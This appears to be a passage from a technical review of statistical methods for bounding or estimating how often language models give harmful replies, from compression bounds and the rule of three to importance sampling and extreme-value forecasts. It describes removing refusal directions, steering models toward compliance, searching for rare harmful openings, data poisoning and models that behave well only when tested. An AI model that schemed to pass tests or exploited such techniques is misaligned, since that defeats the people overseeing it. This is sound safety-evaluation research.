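The theories must also predict harm itself, not just records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and an otherwise identical one that predicts only the records fit the data equally well, so more data won't show which is right. The guardrail can still keep both as plausible and treat tampering with the records as harmful.

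In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask whether a trained network could serve as the predictor in such a guardrail. They propose training it to approximate the Bayesian posterior, using data that distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody wrote X". Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. When the predictor is in use, separate software withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer.

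Their main theorem allows for dangerous predictors whose loss is the same as that of safe ones. It sorts all possible predictors into bands of similar loss and limits the outcome of training as follows:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × F

F is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are random, and C limits how much training can increase that share. The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the guarantee depends on showing that C and F are small. The argument for a small F is that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which would hardly ever happen with random weights. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favors such coordination.

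These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements. The paper gives requirements for separating facts from claims, but not a finished algorithm. The theorem measures harm by the ideal posterior's predictions, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal. It also excludes honest mistakes, misuse and adversarial prompts. The argument about C assumes that nobody has manipulated the training data, since a few hundred poisoned documents could supply the missing signal.

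## Bounding or estimating a harmful behavior directly

A guarantee that compares a model with a trusted reference is only as good as the reference. Measuring how often any model, including the reference, misbehaves requires counting harmful replies. These counts can support either a proven bound on the probability of harm or an estimate without a guarantee.

### Harm as the loss in a compression bound

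With a loss of 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, the range is 1 and the expected loss is q, the probability of a harmful reply. Each sample is a user's prompt together with the random numbers that determine the model's reply. If q̂ is the share of harmful replies among m samples, the basic compression bound becomes

q ≤ q̂ + √[(L ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / 2m]

At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA2-7B has a compressed size L ln 2 of 9.7 billion nats. With 1.2 trillion samples, the penalty is about 6% even if none of the replies was harmful.

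A faster version applies when there are no harmful replies at all. A model with a probability q of harm gets through m samples cleanly with probability (1 − q)^m, which is at most e^(−qm). Setting this equal to the model's share of the failure probability, 2^(−L)δ, gives

q ≤ (L ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / m

The ceiling is now about 0.8%. Lowering it to one in a million would take nearly 10¹⁶ clean samples.

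Even a sample size of 1.2 trillion is optimistic, because that is the number of tokens in the Amber corpus, and each sample here is a whole reply that somebody has judged. At its mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would take about 16 months to produce 1.2 trillion replies. With 1.2 billion replies, the faster bound would be about 8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

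The penalty shrinks if developers use the data to choose only a small part of the system. Zhu and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their distilled student kept 84 to 97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning, and its update was on average about 15,000 times more compressible than the teacher's. Their guarantee on accuracy has a penalty of 6 to 11 percentage points. If an upper bound on the rate of harm had the same penalty, it would be at least 6% even for a student that never misbehaved in training.

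Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, kept the model fixed and optimized only the instruction placed before each input. They measured an instruction's size as minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it, so natural wording makes an instruction smaller. They asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments. When the language model used to measure size was first given a short description of the task, the instruction "Is this hate speech?" had a size of 17.4 nats. Its test error was 11.2%, and the bound on its error, at 90% confidence, was 46.8%. (The formula in the paper gives about 61% for the stated 160 examples, so the published bound may be too low.) A much longer instruction, optimized for accuracy alone, had a lower training error, but its size was 83 nats and its bound was above 100%.

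### The rule of three

If developers finish a model before anyone draws the test prompts, the size term vanishes from the faster bound. At 95% confidence, n clean trials give

q ≤ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if q were above 3/n, the chance of n clean trials would be below e⁻³, which is just under 5%. The rule doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it works equally well for models of any size.

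The same formula shows the price of using the test data to choose something. These are the clean trials needed for a ceiling of one in a million at 95% confidence:

| What developers chose using the data | Size (nats) | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights of LLaMA2-7B, at 2 bits each | 9.7 billion | 9.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| An update of one kilobyte | 5,545 | 5.5 billion |
| A short instruction | 17.4 | 20 million |
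| One of ten finished models | 2.3 | 5.3 million |
| Nothing | 0 | 3 million |

The ceiling rises slowly as the required confidence increases. Its numerator goes from 3 at 95% confidence to 4.6 at 99% and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million chance of error. The same set of replies can also be used to bound many behaviors. Splitting the 5% chance of error evenly among 1,000 behaviors, all defined in advance, gives a ceiling of about 10/n for all of them.

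Establishing a low ceiling on the rate of harmful responses takes many trials. A service that produces a hundred million responses a day would need a ceiling of one in ten billion to make harm unlikely on any given day. Establishing that ceiling takes 30 billion trials without a harmful response, which is equivalent to 300 days of the service's traffic.

The rule also depends on how people run the test. If the judge misses half of all harmful replies, independently from case to case, the ceiling doubles to 6/n. If the prompts that cause harm are up to B times as common in use as in the test, the ceiling becomes 3B/n. The test gives no ceiling for prompts that its population doesn't contain. If developers find a failure, patch the model and run the same prompts again, they have used those prompts to help choose the model, so they need new ones.

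### Many prompts or many replies

A harmful reply can be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because the prompts that can lead to it seldom do. A test therefore has to sample both prompts and the model's replies to them.

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger that always produces harm. A test with 10,000 prompts and 100 replies to each yields a million replies, but it has a 90% chance of missing the trigger. With one reply to each of a million prompts, that chance is about one in 22,000. If the first test finds no harm, the rule of three justifies a ceiling of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of harm, because only the prompts are independent trials. A million harmless replies to a single prompt would justify a ceiling of 3 in a million for that prompt only.

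The theorem of Zhu and colleagues has the same structure. Its penalty is proportional to 1 + 1/√n, where n is the number of answers sampled per prompt. Sampling infinitely many answers instead of one only halves the penalty, and reducing it further requires more prompts.

### Clopper–Pearson intervals

When some trials are harmful, the Clopper–Pearson interval replaces the rule of three. If x of n independent trials are harmful, the upper end of a 95% interval is the value of q at which x or fewer harmful trials has probability 2.5%. The lower end is the value at which x or more has that probability. The interval contains the true q at least 95% of the time, whatever q is, and it doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for rare events.

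| Harmful replies in a million trials | 95% interval for q, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

The first row has 3.7 instead of 3 because the interval reserves half of the 5% for errors at the lower limit. With only an upper limit, a ceiling of one in a million requires 3 million trials if there are no failures and 4.7 million if there is one.

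*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies these intervals to a language model's replies to one fixed prompt. The paper notes that the lower end of the interval is usually zero for a safety-trained model, because a feasible number of samples contains no harmful reply. Such a result can't show whether the model never gives harmful replies or gives them too rarely to appear in the sample.

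### Lower bounds that are certain

The main contribution is a lower bound that holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence. All possible replies form a tree, in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. The probabilities of any harmful replies found in the tree add up to a lower bound, because their sum can't exceed the total probability of all harmful replies. The search can use guesswork, because a bad guess only makes the bound lower.

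Nazeri and colleagues require a judge that, once it classifies a partial reply as harmful, also classifies every continuation of it as harmful. One harmful opening then accounts for all its continuations. To find such openings, they average the model's internal activations separately over harmful and harmless replies and take the difference as a "harmful direction". Their search repeatedly extends the partial reply that best combines high probability with activations in this direction.

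With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per experiment, they got these results at temperature 1, where the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, considering the 10 most probable tokens at each step:

| Model and request | Certain lower bound | Clopper–Pearson upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive, for a "peaceful" purpose | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 28% or less |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5% |
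| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, how to rob a bank | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10% |

The upper bounds are loose because 1,000 tokens make only a dozen to several dozen complete replies. The lower bounds are more informative. Ordinary sampling would need millions of replies to find an event with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the search found examples and proved that the probability is at least that high. More computation can only raise the bound. The search also found a rare opening token after which the model consistently gave the ingredients.

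A similar search would not give a useful upper bound, because it would have to find harmless replies that together account for nearly all the probability, and there are far too many of them.

So this method can prove that a model fails a safety requirement, but not that it meets one. The bound for Phi-4 may also be many orders of magnitude below the true value. In the first three experiments, the judge only checked whether a reply contained any of three keywords, so the guarantee covers only the probability that a keyword appears. One reply that counted as harmful named a common networking package and warned that hacking is illegal.

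Each bound also covers only one prompt. An attacker who keeps sending the bomb request to Llama would need at most about 2.4 million attempts on average to succeed. But if that exact request makes up one in ten million ordinary prompts, the bound implies only that it contributes at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ to q.

### Estimating rare replies to one prompt

An estimate can reach smaller probabilities than a guaranteed ceiling, at the price of an assumption that may be wrong. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws replies from a different model that misbehaves often and corrects for the difference. If U is the unsafe model, then

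M(A | c) = the average, over replies x from U, of M(x | c)/U(x | c) if x is harmful, and 0 otherwise

Suppose 250 of 500 replies sampled from U are harmful, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely under U as under M. Each then counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful reply, so the estimated rate of harmful replies under M is (250/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from M would most likely contain no harmful ones.

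The unsafe model U is the original model M with a vector added to its internal activations that pushes it away from refusing. A strong push makes harmful replies common, but it also makes U write replies that M would hardly ever write, and the estimate becomes erratic. U therefore mixes some of M's predictions into each step and uses only M's predictions after a certain number of tokens. An automatic search on a tenth of the prompts picks the settings.

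The estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer. Five hundred samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000.

Much smaller estimates have not been checked this way. The estimate for Phi-4 on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 × 10⁻¹². But 10,000 replies without harm show only that a probability is below about 3 in 10,000. The comparison also left out every prompt for which the ordinary samples contained no harm.

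The method assumes that U often produces every kind of harmful reply that M produces, which could be false. If U almost never produces one kind, the formula is still correct on average, but a typical run will miss that kind and give too low an estimate. For example, if half of M's harmful replies are of a type that U writes once in a million samples, 500 samples will almost always give about half the true value. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

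Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate instead of reweighting. They take Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the refusal direction removed, and blend the two models' token scores in varying proportions. When the modified version has enough weight, the blend complies with harmful requests often enough to measure. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's weight increases, so they extend the line to estimate the original's rate. If the rate is 10% when the original has a weight of 0.5 and 1% at 0.7, the estimate for the original alone, at a weight of 1, is about 0.03%.

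They tested whether the method could predict which harmful requests the original model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, using requests it had refused 100 times out of 100. The method ranked the requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies. A good ranking doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate, since multiplying them all by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged. The extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but only a version of it that used the plain unsafe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings.

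### Estimating rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the opposite case, in which all the uncertainty comes from the input because the model always outputs the most probable next token. They estimate how often a random input makes the model output a particular token.

The experiments used transformers with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of artificial input, such as random English words or fragments of computer code, with each token drawn independently. Running the models on 4.3 billion random inputs gave the true frequency of each output token, and the targets were tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

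Two methods use importance sampling on inputs. One measures how much each input token tends to raise the target's score and favors the tokens that raise it when sampling. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

The other methods estimate the target's probability without searching for an input that triggers it. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the activations just before the output into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across samples, turning 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simpler baseline fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

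Their squared errors on a logarithmic scale correspond to these typical (root mean square) errors:

| Method | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | Factor of 13 | Factor of 14 |
| Bell curve | Factor of 11 | Factor of 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Factor of 7 | Factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | Factor of 4 | Factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | Factor of 6 | Factor of 5 |

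These errors make the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true frequencies of other tokens. In practice, nobody would know those frequencies.

Importance sampling assumes that the search can find inputs that trigger the behavior. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from the input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The search could likewise fail to find a well-hidden trigger. Quadratic logit decomposition avoids the search but assumes independence, and its errors stopped shrinking at a level worse than importance sampling's, even with many more samples.

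They hope such methods could eventually detect a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Testers would need an input distribution that gives some probability to anything the model might see in use. The experiments are far from this goal because they look at single tokens after random strings, while real harms involve long replies to natural prompts.

### Scoring an estimate

An estimate that is ten times too low is usually more dangerous than one that is ten times too high. Wu and Hilton's main score, the Itakura–Saito loss, reflects this. The loss is p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, where p is the true probability and e is the estimate, so it is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling returns whenever it finds no triggering input.

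*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so there is no need to adjust the estimates using the true answers. The score also has a setting for how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate. It is "proper", meaning that an honest best estimate has the lowest expected loss.

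They also tested a new method on Wu and Hilton's inputs and models. It starts with 2,000 points in the space of activations and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token. It then refills the population with slightly altered copies of the survivors and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the survival rates. At 40% per round, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

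When the score counted overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition won because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer quadratic logit decomposition for that reason, even though it is less accurate.

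The new method depends on a simple formula for how activations vary across inputs. When the formula doesn't match the rare, extreme activations, the estimate can be far too low, and some of the points the method explores may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu call the results diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

Even the "true" frequencies are uncertain for rare tokens. A token with a frequency of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. For four appearances, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about a quarter of the measured frequency to 2.6 times it.

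### Forecasting from a test to a deployment

Jones and colleagues account for both kinds of rarity together. They first measure the probability of a harmful output for each of 100 to 1,000 test prompts, then forecast the highest such probability across a much larger set of prompts.

The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. It relies on the assumption that −ln p falls as a power of N, where p is the probability of the harmful behavior on the riskiest of N prompts. The power is fitted to the ten riskiest test prompts. For example, suppose p is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in N, p is about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts.

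For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts of the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test prompts.

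They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 prompts, each answered once, would produce a harmful output. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average. The chance of a harmful output could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one.

Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the keyword would appear were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether that probability would exceed one half.

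Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the rest. The predictions were close, but this was easier than predicting the response to new requests, because the set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests and the random split put versions of the same request in both parts.

Both forecasts assume that test prompts and future prompts come from the same population. Attackers violate this assumption when they change their prompts in response to refusals. For the request on which Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², one ordinary rewording raised the estimate by a factor of 300 million, to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

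The forecasts also assume that the trend among the ten riskiest test prompts continues. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and they expect the trend to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. A day of ChatGPT's traffic is more than a million times larger than a test with 1,000 prompts. The trend also would not reflect a trigger unlike any of the test prompts.
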